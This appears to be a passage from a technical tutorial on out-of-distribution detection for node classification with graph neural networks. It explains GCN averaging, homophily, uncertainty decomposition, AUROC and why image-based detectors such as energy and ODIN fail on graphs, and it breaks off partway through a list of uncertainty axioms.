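# Out-of-distribution detection for node classification on graphs

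## Node classification and what it means for a node to be out of distribution

Node classification is the task of predicting a category for each item in a network when only some of the items already have one. The items are the nodes of a graph, and the links between them are its edges. In a citation graph, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the category might be the paper's research topic. A classifier learns from the papers that have a topic and predicts topics for the rest. It can only choose among the topics in its training data, so it assigns one of them even to a paper about something else, sometimes with high confidence.

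Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag such nodes before anyone relies on the prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of online payments. A model trained on past transactions may encounter a new pattern of fraud, and a detector could hold those transactions for further checks instead of letting them be approved or rejected automatically.

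A node is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training nodes, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. A detector can judge photographs one at a time. Nodes are harder to judge because the prediction for a node also depends on its neighbours, and an ID node can have OOD neighbours.

### Attributed graphs and the graph convolutional network

The usual input is an attributed graph, described by two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column for each node, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and $0$ otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per feature. Some nodes also have a label $y_i$, which is one of $C$ classes.

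Cora, a citation graph, is the standard small example. It has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics. Each paper's features are a bag of words, which records which of 1,433 words occur in the paper. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, ignored the direction of the citations and trained on only 20 labelled papers per topic, about 5% of the graph. In Amazon-Photo, the 7,650 nodes are products, an edge joins two products that customers often buy together, and the label is the product's category.

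Graph neural networks (GNNs) compute each node's prediction from its own features and those of nodes around it. The standard one is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. One layer of it is

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right),\qquad H^{(0)}=X.$$

Here $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an added loop from each node to itself, so that each node keeps part of its own information. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges, including the loop. Node $j$ therefore contributes to its neighbour $i$ with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, each node has $C$ numbers, called logits, which the softmax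 function turns into class probabilities. With two layers, the usual depth, a prediction depends on nodes up to two edges away.

Take three papers in a chain, where A cites B and B cites C. Give each paper a single feature, which is 1 if the word "neural" occurs in it and 0 if not, and suppose that A and B contain the word and C does not. With the loops included, A and C have degree 2 and B has degree 3. Leaving out $W$ and $\sigma$, one layer gives:

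- A: $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}\cdot 1\approx 0.91$
- B: $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}\cdot 0\approx 0.74$
- C: $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0\approx 0.41$

(This is commonly called averaging, although the weights do not quite sum to 1.) B and C were 1 apart and are now 0.33 apart. A second step reduces the distance to 0.28. If C is the out-of-distribution paper, it now looks less unusual than it did, and B looks slightly less ordinary.

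### Homophily

Averaging over neighbours helps classification most readily when edges tend to join nodes of the same class, a tendency called homophily. The opposite tendency is called heterophily. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (Platonov, Babenko and colleagues, 2022) illustrates homophily with papers that mostly cite work from their own area, and heterophily with dating networks and with fraudsters, who rarely connect to other fraudsters.

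The simplest measure, edge homophily, is the fraction of edges whose two ends share a class. Platonov and colleagues object that its value depends on the number of classes. If every node has exactly one neighbour from each class, the graph has no preference for like or unlike, yet edge homophily is 0.5 with two classes and 0.1 with ten. They recommend adjusted homophily, which subtracts the value that random wiring would produce:

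$$h_{adj}=\frac{h_{edge}-\sum_k \bar p(k)^2}{1-\sum_k \bar p(k)^2},$$

where $\bar p(k)$ is the share of all edge ends that belong to class $k$. In the three-paper chain, let A and B share a topic and let C have another. One of the two edges joins like with like, so edge homophily is 0.5. But the first topic holds three of the four edge ends, and random wiring would already give $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$. Adjusted homophily is therefore $-1/3$, on the heterophilous side.

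Most standard datasets are strongly homophilous. The figures below come from *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2024).

| Dataset | Nodes | Number of nodes | Edges | Classes | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | papers | 2,995 | 16,316 | 7 | 78.9% |
| Citeseer | papers | 4,230 | 10,674 | 6 | 94.9% |
| PubMed | papers | 19,717 | 88,648 | 3 | 80.2% |
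| Amazon Photo | products | 7,650 | 238,162 | 8 | 82.7% |
| Amazon Computers | products | 13,752 | 491,722 | 10 | 77.7% |
| Coauthor CS | authors | 18,333 | 163,788 | 15 | 80.8% |
| Coauthor Physics | authors | 34,493 | 495,924 | 5 | 93.1% |

Datasets with the same or similar names can differ. Kipf and Welling's Citeseer has 3,327 papers, not 4,230, and CoraML is related to Cora but has different papers and features. Edge counts also vary. Kipf and Welling list 44,338 edges for PubMed, almost exactly half the figure in the table, presumably because the later count includes each edge once in each direction.

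Homophily also depends on the label being predicted. Amazon-Ratings, one of the datasets in *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* by Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues (2026), is a co-purchase graph like the two Amazon graphs above, but its label is the product's average customer rating, grouped into five classes. People who buy a camera often buy another photographic product with it, but there is much less reason to expect the two products to have the same rating.

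Homophily concerns the classes of connected nodes and does not determine how ID and OOD nodes connect. An edge between a physics paper and a biology paper is heterophilous, but both papers are ID if both topics were in the training data. A mixed edge joins an ID node to an OOD node, so a graph can have many heterophilous edges but few mixed ones.

### Transductive and inductive training

Kipf and Welling used the transductive setting. They hid the labels of the test papers during training but left the papers in the graph, with their words and citations. In the inductive setting, the experimenter removes the test nodes and their edges before training and puts them back only for the test.

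The choice depends mostly on the application in ordinary classification, but in OOD detection it determines whether the supposedly unfamiliar nodes influence the model. Suppose that in the chain, A and B have labels and C belongs to a topic withheld from training. In transductive training, C's features enter B's representation with weight 0.41, so C affects the training error on B and therefore the parameters the model learns. Fuchsgruber and colleagues regard this as a leak of OOD information, so they remove OOD nodes and their edges from the training graph in their main experiments. In *Graph Posterior Network*, Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) withheld the labels of the left-out classes but kept their nodes in the graph.

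As a side effect, inductive training can shift the representations of ordinary nodes between training and testing. With C removed for training, B, an ordinary paper, has one neighbour fewer, and its value after one layer is 1.0. When C returns for the test, B's value falls to 0.74.

Which setting is more realistic depends on the application. A library sorting a fixed archive has all of its papers from the start, but when a new type of user joins a social network, the classifier's training data does not include those users.

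### Four ways for a node to be out of distribution

What counts as OOD depends partly on what the detector is meant to catch. Cai and colleagues point out that data from a new domain but with familiar classes is ID if the aim is to catch unknown classes, and OOD if the aim is to catch unknown sources. The same output can therefore be right under one definition and wrong under the other. Four kinds of departure from the ID data recur in work on nodes.

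A node can be out of distribution because its features are unusual. Stadler and colleagues describe a node as having a position in feature space and another in the network, and an experimenter can change the first without changing the second. They do this by replacing the features of randomly chosen nodes with noise. When the features are a bag of words, the milder noise marks each word as present or absent with equal probability. The more extreme noise draws each feature from a normal distribution, which produces negative and fractional values that never occur in a bag of words. Fuchsgruber and colleagues add a subtler version that includes each word with a probability equal to its frequency in the dataset, so the altered node has a realistic number of words but an unlikely combination of them.

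Setting each feature by a coin toss changes nodes more in some datasets than in others. In CoraML, an average paper contains about 50 of the 2,879 words (1.75%), and the coin toss raises that to about 1,440. In Amazon Photo, an average product already has about 260 of the 745 features (35%), so the coin toss raises that only to about 370.

The second kind is a node from an unseen class. Benchmarks use a left-out-class test, which withholds some classes from training and counts their nodes as OOD. For CoraML, Fuchsgruber and colleagues leave out three of the seven topics, so 1,650 of the 2,995 papers are ID. In a homophilous graph, the nodes of a left-out class mostly link to each other, so the OOD nodes form clusters. Randomly chosen nodes with noisy features are instead scattered among ID nodes, and nearly all of them have mixed edges.

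A node can also have familiar features and a familiar class but an unusual position or neighbourhood. Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) explain how this arises in practice in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*. People tend to label important web pages or highly cited papers first, and a program that collects data by following links starts in one region of the graph. The model then has to make predictions for obscure or distant nodes. Benchmarks simulate this structural shift by ranking nodes on a structural property and treating one end of the ranking as OOD.

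Finally, a node may be OOD because it comes from another graph or a later period. *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses social networks of players on the streaming site Twitch, one per region, with the German graph as ID and the Spanish, French and Russian graphs as OOD. In ogbn-Arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, it treats papers from before 2015 as ID and papers from after 2017 as OOD. It also uses artificial OOD graphs generated by a random model.

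This last kind is the least pure, because the features, the links and the mix of classes can all change at once from one region or year to another. Bazhenov and colleagues note that older papers have had more time to collect citations, so a split by date also separates papers by popularity. In the Twitch test, no edge connects one region to another, so a method that averages anything over neighbours cannot mix ID with OOD nodes.

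### Two kinds of uncertainty

A detector gives each node a score that is higher when the node is more likely to be OOD. Many detectors use a measure of the model's uncertainty as the score, but only epistemic uncertainty is relevant. This is uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. More data would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. Woodley and colleagues apply this distinction to graphs, where a node may be uncertain because its neighbourhood is ambiguous or because the training data contain too few nodes like it. For example, a paper that cites two known topics equally is hard to classify because its neighbourhood is ambiguous, but it is not OOD.

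The entropy of the predicted probabilities, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$, measures how spread out a prediction is. It is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes, it is high for either reason and cannot tell them apart. The common remedy is to train an ensemble, that is, several copies of the model from different random starting weights. If member $m$ of $M$ predicts $p_m$ and the average prediction is $\bar p$, then

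$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\left[H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m} H(p_m)\right]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The epistemic term measures the disagreement between members. Suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for a node. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both members had predicted (0.5, 0.5), the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric.

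The decomposition is widely used, but *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) questions both measures and the idea that the two uncertainties should add up. One of its criticisms, as summarised in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), is that the epistemic term is not highest under complete ignorance. For two classes, one natural picture of knowing nothing is a very large ensemble whose members spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1. Its epistemic term is only 0.28 bits, about half that of the two members above.

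A more direct problem for OOD detection is that the epistemic term is exactly zero when both members predict (0.9, 0.1), even for a node unlike anything in training. *Position* (2026) argues on related grounds that disagreement within an ensemble cannot reliably indicate novelty. "Epistemic uncertainty" is therefore best read as the name of what these formulas are meant to measure, which a given formula may or may not do. Other formulas are meant to measure the same thing with a single model, for instance one that outputs evidence, a count of how much support each class has.

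### AUROC

Researchers evaluate a detector by running it on a mixture of ID and OOD nodes and checking how well its scores separate the two groups. They usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD node gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ID node, with ties counted as half.

Suppose two OOD nodes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ID nodes score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The OOD node at 0.9 scores higher than all three ID nodes, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The OOD node therefore scores higher in five of the six OOD-ID pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it, and no one has to choose a threshold above which a node counts as OOD.

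Random scores give 50%. A value below 50% means that OOD nodes tend to get lower uncertainty than ID nodes. Flipping the sign of every score in the example would turn 83% into 17%. In principle, a detector at 17% separates the nodes as well as one at 83%, but its user would need examples of OOD nodes to discover that the scores are reversed, and such examples are usually unavailable in deployment.

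## Why detectors built for images fail on nodes

Several OOD detectors for image classifiers existed before researchers turned to graphs. The easiest way to adapt one to nodes was to replace the image network with a GNN and keep the same OOD score. Four of these scores are common baselines: maximum softmax probability, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and energy. They work very well on some graphs but do worse than random guessing on others.

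### The four scores

All four need only an already trained classifier. Woodley and colleagues call such methods post-hoc. Below, $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for input $x$, $p_c(x)$ is its softmax probability, and $u$ is the detector's score.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the probability of the predicted class:

$$u_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_c p_c(x).$$

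Maximum softmax probability (MSP) relies on a classifier spreading its probability over several classes when an input is unfamiliar. The classifier also does this for ambiguous in-distribution nodes, so MSP cannot distinguish them from unfamiliar ones.

ODIN, by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, usually a large number, and it shifts the input by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

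$$p_c(x;T)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)/T}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}},\qquad \tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\log\max_c p_c(x;T)\right),\qquad u_{\text{ODIN}}(x)=1-\max_c p_c(\tilde x;T).$$

With images, the shift tends to raise confidence more for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. This assumes that a small change to the input is meaningful, as when a pixel becomes slightly brighter, but a node feature that records whether a word occurs in a paper has no meaningful value between yes and no. On a graph, the user must also decide whether to shift only the node's own features or its neighbours' too, because both affect the logits.

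The Mahalanobis score, by Lee and colleagues (2018), ignores the logits and measures how far the input lies from the training data. Let $z$ be the input's latent representation, the vector that the network computes before the logits. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean representation of the training examples in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix that all classes share. Then

$$u_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

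The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, and that there are enough labelled examples to estimate that covariance. Labels are often scarce on graphs. On Cora, Wu and colleagues use a GCN with 64 hidden units and at most 140 labelled papers, so a covariance matrix for those units would have 2,080 distinct entries to estimate from at most 140 examples.

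Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced the energy score as a detector:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}.$$

Energy is within $\log C$ of minus the largest logit, so it mostly measures that logit's size, whereas MSP depends only on differences between logits. For example, logits of (10, 8) and (2, 0) both give a top probability of 0.88, but their energies are −10.13 and −2.13. An energy-based detector therefore ranks the second input as more likely to be out-of-distribution, on the assumption that large logits mean strong support from the training data.

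Wu and colleagues offer a justification for that assumption: training on ID nodes lowers their energy overall. The effect depends on how well the classifier fits the node. If a small gradient step of size $\eta$ acts directly on the logits of a node with true class $y$, its energy changes by

$$\Delta E\approx\eta\left(\sum_c p_c^2-p_y\right).$$

The bracket is never positive when the true class has the highest probability. But if the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.3 and a wrong class 0.7, the bracket is $0.58-0.3=0.28$, and the step raises the energy. The argument also covers only ID nodes, and nothing in ordinary training pushes up the energy of OOD nodes.

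### Averaging hides the anomalous node

Because a GCN averages over neighbours, an unusual node affects the scores of others and they affect its own.

Suppose a node's features change, and that it and every node around it have degree 10, counting self-loops. Ignoring the learned weights and the non-linear function, one GCN layer passes 10% of the change to the node itself and 10% to each of its nine neighbours. Because these shares are equal, the layer's output can't be used to identify which of the ten nodes changed. After a second layer, the node still has 10% of the change, and a neighbour has $(2+s)/100$ of it, where $s$ is the number of neighbours the two have in common. A neighbour with none in common has only 2%. If all ten nodes link to each other, they each have 10%, and the source again can't be identified.

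Stadler and colleagues tested this dilution by altering one node at a time and comparing its uncertainty before and after. When they set each feature by a coin toss, detecting the altered nodes from a GCN's energy gave an AUROC of 66.26% on CoraML, 59.07% on Amazon Photo and 48.54% on Arxiv. The GCN still classified 78.90% of the altered CoraML papers correctly, because their neighbours supplied enough information to recover the topic. That same information makes the anomaly hard to detect.

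The same experiment tested the paper's own model, GPN, which computes evidence from each node's features before averaging it along the edges. On CoraML, the evidence from features alone detected coin-toss noise with an AUROC of 89.47%. Averaging removed most of this information and lowered the AUROC to 55.23%.

Leakage to neighbours is a bigger problem when many nodes are anomalous. Fuchsgruber and colleagues altered half of the nodes in each graph, and they note that corrupted features also change the energy of unaltered nodes nearby. If each node has a 50% chance of being altered, a node with five neighbours has a 97% chance of having at least one altered neighbour. Most of the unaltered nodes in such a test therefore receive some noise. With coin-toss features, energy had an AUROC of 58.6% on CoraML.

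### Scoring nodes separately wastes information

Averaging can also help. Nodes from left-out classes tend to form clusters, so the scores of an OOD node's neighbours are further evidence about it. The four image scores do not use this evidence. A GCN mixes features before it computes the logits, but the detector then scores each node from its own logits or representation.

Scoring each node without its neighbours can greatly reduce detection accuracy. Suppose that energies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around −5 for ID nodes and −4 for OOD nodes. A detector that uses only each node's own energy has an AUROC of 76%. If each node also has eight neighbours of its own kind with independent errors, averaging the nine energies reduces the standard deviation to one third and raises AUROC to 98%. Real gains are smaller because neighbours share features, which makes their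 errors correlated, and because edges between ID and OOD nodes mix the two groups' energies.

In contrast to the noise tests, and as expected, Stadler and colleagues found that averaging GPN's evidence over the graph improved detection of left-out classes. AUROC rose from 80.95% to 86.28% on CoraML and from 76.57% to 91.98% on Amazon Photo. In *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026), passing energy scores along edges also raised AUROC, by up to 18.2 points on Twitch, without any change to the trained model.

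Dilution and wasted information therefore need opposite fixes, because a lone anomaly is easier to find from its own features, while a cluster of OOD nodes is easier to find from the group as a whole.

### Extreme inputs can look confident

MSP and energy have another weakness that does not come from the graph. The last layer of a classifier is usually affine, meaning that each logit is a weighted sum plus a constant:

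$$f_y(z)=w_y^\top z+b_y.$$

A logit grows without bound as the representation moves in a direction that raises it. In a simple example, a one-dimensional representation $z$ gives two classes the logits $z$ and $-z$, and the training nodes lie near $1$ and $-1$. At $z=1$, the top probability is 0.88 and the energy is −1.13. At $z=10$, far outside the training data, the top probability is almost 1 and the energy is −10. By both scores, the distant point looks more in-distribution than a typical training node, and only points between the classes, near $z=0$, look uncertain.

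Fuchsgruber and colleagues state the problem for energy in terms of probability density. A common reading of energy is that it equals minus the log of a density over representations, up to a constant, so that low energy means many similar training examples. That density would be

$$p(z)=\frac{e^{-E(z)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int\sum_y e^{w_y^\top z+b_y}\,dz.$$

A density must integrate to 1, so $Z$ must be finite. Their Proposition 4.1 proves that it is infinite for every affine last layer. The proof has three steps:

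1. Choose any class $y$ and let $H_y$ be the set of all $z$ with $w_y^\top z\ge 0$. If $w_y$ is not zero, this is half of the space. If $w_y$ is zero, it is the whole space. Its volume is infinite in both cases.
2. Every term in the integral is positive. Dropping the other classes, and everything outside $H_y$, can therefore only make the integral smaller: $Z\ge\int_{H_y}e^{w_y^\top z+b_y}\,dz$.
3. Inside $H_y$ the exponent is at least $b_y$, so $Z\ge e^{b_y}\int_{H_y}1\,dz=\infty$.

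The proof integrates over all possible representations, but hidden layers often produce only non-negative numbers. Even over non-negative representations alone, the integral is infinite unless every weight of every class is negative, which is rare.

An infinite $Z$ shows that energy is not a log-density, but it does not by itself make a detector rank nodes wrongly, since a constant energy would also give an infinite $Z$ without favouring extreme inputs. The wrong rankings arise in directions where some logit grows, because energy falls there without limit, but in directions where every logit falls, energy rises as it should. Fuchsgruber and colleagues add a Gaussian term to the score so that energy rises far from the training data in every direction.

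The Mahalanobis score does not have this flaw, since it grows with distance from the class means. It can still miss an anomaly that the earlier layers have averaged away.

### An AUROC of 0.32%

The clearest example of the reversal is in the experiments of Stadler and colleagues. When they replaced node features with normally distributed noise, which any detector should notice, the energy of a GCN had an AUROC of 0.32% on CoraML. In almost every pair of an altered and an unaltered node, the altered node had lower uncertainty. The uncertainty in the same classifier's predicted probabilities had an AUROC of 9.34%, so the problem was not confined to energy. The classifier also assigned the correct class to only 18.37% of the altered nodes, in a graph with seven classes.

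This can happen because logits are unbounded. If the features are ones and zeros, an average CoraML paper, with about 50 words, has a feature vector of length about 7, while a vector of 2,879 standard normal draws has a length of about 54. Averaging over neighbours shrinks the disturbance, but it can still be large enough to produce bigger logits than any real paper does. In Amazon Photo, the two lengths are closer, at about 16 and 27, and the reversal is slightly weaker, with an AUROC of 6.42%. On Arxiv, where the features are 128 real numbers derived from word embeddings, energy's AUROC was 48.53%, which is close to chance.

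To mislead the energy score, an input has to be extreme in a direction that raises some logit. Coin-toss features also lengthen the CoraML vector, to about 38, yet energy had an AUROC above 50% on them. This may be because coin tosses switch on words typical of every topic at once, so that their effects on the logits partly cancel.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues found a milder reversal when they altered half of the nodes. AUROC was 25.7% on CoraML, 28.8% on Coauthor CS and 42.6% on Amazon Photo. A likely reason is that many unaltered nodes had altered neighbours, so their energy fell too. The reversal also occurred with three architectures other than the GCN. On the same kind of noise, energy had an AUROC between 42.2% and 44.1% with GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE. When a GCN's weights were limited in how much they could stretch its inputs, AUROC stayed between 2.6% and 17.9% at the three limits tried.

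A simple check for negative values in a bag of words would catch this noise. The result matters more for features with no natural limit, such as payment amounts, where an extreme value is possible and may be what the detector should flag.

### Where the image scores work and where they fail

Despite the reversal, Wu and colleagues found that image scores can still be useful on graphs, though the results were uneven. They tested all four scores with the same two-layer GCN design. For Cora, Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS, they created OOD nodes by leaving out classes, generating new edges at random, or making new features by interpolation. The table gives AUROC in percent.

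| Test | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, altered structure | 70.90 | 49.92 | 46.68 | 71.73 |
| Cora, interpolated features | 85.39 | 49.88 | 49.93 | 86.15 |
| Cora, left-out classes | 91.36 | 49.80 | 67.62 | 91.40 |
| Amazon Photo, altered structure | 98.27 | 93.24 | 71.69 | 98.51 |
| Amazon Photo, interpolated features | 97.31 | 81.15 | 76.50 | 97.87 |
| Amazon Photo, left-out classes | 93.97 | 65.97 | 73.25 | 93.81 |
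| Coauthor CS, altered structure | 95.30 | 52.14 | 80.46 | 96.18 |
| Coauthor CS, interpolated features | 97.05 | 51.54 | 93.23 | 97.88 |
| Coauthor CS, left-out classes | 94.88 | 51.44 | 85.36 | 95.87 |
| Twitch, other regions | 33.59 | 58.16 | 55.68 | 51.24 |
| Arxiv, later papers | 63.91 | 55.07 | 56.92 | 64.20 |

MSP and energy do well in most of the artificial tests but badly on Twitch and Arxiv. The two perform almost equally everywhere except Twitch, so energy's sensitivity to the overall size of the logits makes little difference on most of these graphs.

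MSP probably reaches 98.27% on Amazon Photo partly because of how the test alters the graph's structure. The OOD nodes are in a separate, randomly wired graph, so they have no ID neighbours to dilute the anomaly. The random edges also connect products from many categories. Averaging over about 31 neighbours per product gives most nodes a similar mixture of categories, so the classifier has low confidence in its predictions for them. MSP reaches only 70.90% on Cora, where a paper has about four neighbours and an average over four random papers can still resemble a single topic. Averaging can therefore expose an anomaly in the edges, even though it hides an anomaly in one node's features. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that detectors on Cora worked better with GNNs than with a network that ignores the edges.

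The Twitch result must have another cause, because no edge joins the German graph to the others. MSP scored below 50% on each of them, with 37.72% for Spain, 21.82% for France and 41.23% for Russia, so the classifier was more confident about users from these regions than about Germans. The task has only two classes, users who stream mature content and users who don't, and the regions differ in size and in how densely users connect. A region where more users resemble clear cases of either class would get confident predictions, even if its users differ from Germans in other ways.

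The overall Twitch figures for ODIN and Mahalanobis aren't comparable with those for MSP and energy, which are means over the three regions. The Mahalanobis figure of 55.68% is the result for Russia alone, and the mean is 47.25%. ODIN's overall figure is 58.16%, but its regional results average 67.44% and include 83.83% on the Spanish graph. No image score is reliable across the regions, but ODIN's overall figure understates how well it did.

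On Arxiv, the classifier labelled only about 54% of the ID papers correctly, so it also has low confidence on many of them, and the newer OOD papers do not stand out.

ODIN's results on Cora look like a technical fault. Its AUROC is within 0.2 points of 50% in all three tests, and its FPR95 is exactly 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD nodes accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID nodes. Random scores would give about 95%. A detector that gave nearly all nodes the same score would reach 100%, because a threshold that accepts most ID nodes would then accept everything. The failure may therefore be due more to how ODIN was set up than to its use on graphs.

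### Do newer experiments show the same pattern?

Later experiments support that suspicion. In *LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran MSP and ODIN again on left-out classes, using a two-layer GCN and language-model features instead of bags of words. ODIN's AUROC was slightly below MSP's on Cora (80.76% versus 81.96%), Citeseer (70.60% versus 71.47%) and PubMed (59.86% versus 60.53%).

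Detectors with similar AUROCs can still differ in practice. On Cora, MSP had an FPR95 of 99.21% and ODIN had 62.74%, so at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID papers, MSP would miss nearly every OOD paper and ODIN would miss about three in five.

Tolloso and Bacciu (2025), in *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, also tested left-out classes and included graphs with strong heterophily. These are their AUROCs in percent:

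| Graph | Type | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | homophilous | 94.47 | 94.17 | 82.49 |
| Reddit2 | homophilous | 43.93 | 43.09 | 68.98 |
| Chameleon | heterophilous | 58.25 | 57.98 | 51.82 |
| Squirrel | heterophilous | 44.47 | 47.28 | 53.79 |
| ArXiv | heterophilous | 50.16 | 48.16 | 59.52 |
| Patents | heterophilous | 43.33 | 43.21 | 58.72 |

No score reaches 60% on a heterophilous graph. Tolloso and Bacciu attribute the difficulty to averaging, which mixes a node's signal with those of neighbours from other classes until the classes become hard to tell apart. Predictions for ID nodes then become uncertain too, so a score based on confidence separates them poorly from OOD nodes. Scores can also fail on homophilous graphs, as energy and ODIN fall below 50% on Reddit2. The Mahalanobis score beats both on four of the six graphs, perhaps because it does not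 rely on the size of the logits.

ODIN can still fail without the symptoms it showed on Cora. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) tested the scores on hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. On one dataset, ODIN had an AUROC of 44.15% on left-out classes, against 78.95% for MSP, and its FPR95 was 96.21%. On all three datasets with MSP results, MSP was weakest when the test altered the structure, with an AUROC of 56% to 60%. This is the reverse of its result on Amazon Photo, so success on one kind of altered structure is little evidence of success on another.

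*What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) lists the four scores on seven datasets but has new results for only two, Citeseer and PubMed. Its figures for the other five match the ones from 2023, either directly or as means over the three artificial tests. On Citeseer and PubMed, MSP and energy average between 77% and 80%, while Mahalanobis gets 49.55% and 62.20%. ODIN is again at about 50%, with an FPR95 of 100%.

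Their comparison of two ways to train the classifier is more informative. The usual way rewards any feature that helps to predict the label, while an information bottleneck also penalises the network for keeping information it does not need for the label. With the same energy formula and no averaging of scores, the information bottleneck raised AUROC from 51.24% to 70.59% on Twitch, from 79.25% to 87.04% on PubMed and from 83.09% to 86.90% on Cora. Part of the failure on Twitch therefore came from what the classifier had learned.

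## Passing evidence between neighbours

The image scores all use a classifier trained only to predict labels. An evidential classifier also outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which separates the prediction from the amount of evidence for it. On a graph, a model can average this evidence over neighbours, as a GCN averages features.

### A distribution over class probabilities

An ordinary classifier gives a node one set of class probabilities, $p=(p_1,\dots,p_C)$. An evidential classifier gives it a distribution over all such sets, usually a Dirichlet distribution:

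$$\mathrm{Dir}(p;\alpha)\propto\prod_{c=1}^{C}p_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad \alpha_c=1+\beta_c.$$

Here $\beta_c\ge 0$ is the evidence for class $c$. It works like a count of training examples of class $c$ that resemble the node, although it need not be a whole number. The prediction is the mean of the distribution, $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$. Since $\alpha_0$ measures the total evidence, $-\alpha_0$ can serve as an epistemic uncertainty score.

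With two classes, a node with no evidence has $\alpha=(1,1)$, and every value of $p_1$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A node with 50 counts for each class has $\alpha=(51,51)$. The prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for both nodes, but the standard deviation of $p_1$ is 0.29 for the first, which is unfamiliar, and 0.05 for the second, which is familiar but ambiguous.

*Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents S-BGCN, an early model of this kind for graphs. It measures lack of evidence by vacuity, $C/\alpha_0$, and conflicting evidence by dissonance. The first node above has a vacuity of 1 and a dissonance of 0, while the second has a vacuity of 0.02 and a dissonance of 0.98.

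S-BGCN is a GCN that outputs evidence directly, and nothing in that design forces the evidence to be low for unfamiliar nodes. The training therefore pulls it towards a rough estimate called GKDE (graph-based kernel Dirichlet distribution estimation). Each labelled node gives every other node some evidence for its own class, and the amount falls with the number of edges $d$ on the shortest path between them:

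$$g(d)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$, a labelled neighbour adds 0.24 counts, a labelled node two edges away adds 0.05, and one three edges away adds 0.004. Nodes far from all labels therefore have high vacuity.

GKDE suits tests that leave out whole classes, because the nodes in those classes are unlabelled and mostly link to each other. On Amazon Photo, GKDE raised the AUROC of vacuity from 64.0% to 93.4%. The gain may depend on which classes are left out, since Stadler and colleagues got only 69.09% from a GKDE-based GCN on the same graph. GKDE also uses only labels and distances, so changes to a node's features don't affect it.

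### Three axioms

Stadler and colleagues first set out how uncertainty on a graph should behave, and then designed a model to match. In plain words, their three axioms are:

1. Without edges, a node's prediction depends only on its own features. The less those features resemble the training data, the more uncertain the prediction.
2. If a node has low epistemic uncertainty by itself, connecting it to other nodes lowers theirs.
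3. A node has higher aleatoric uncertainty if its neighbours are ambiguous by themselves, or if their separate predictions conflict.

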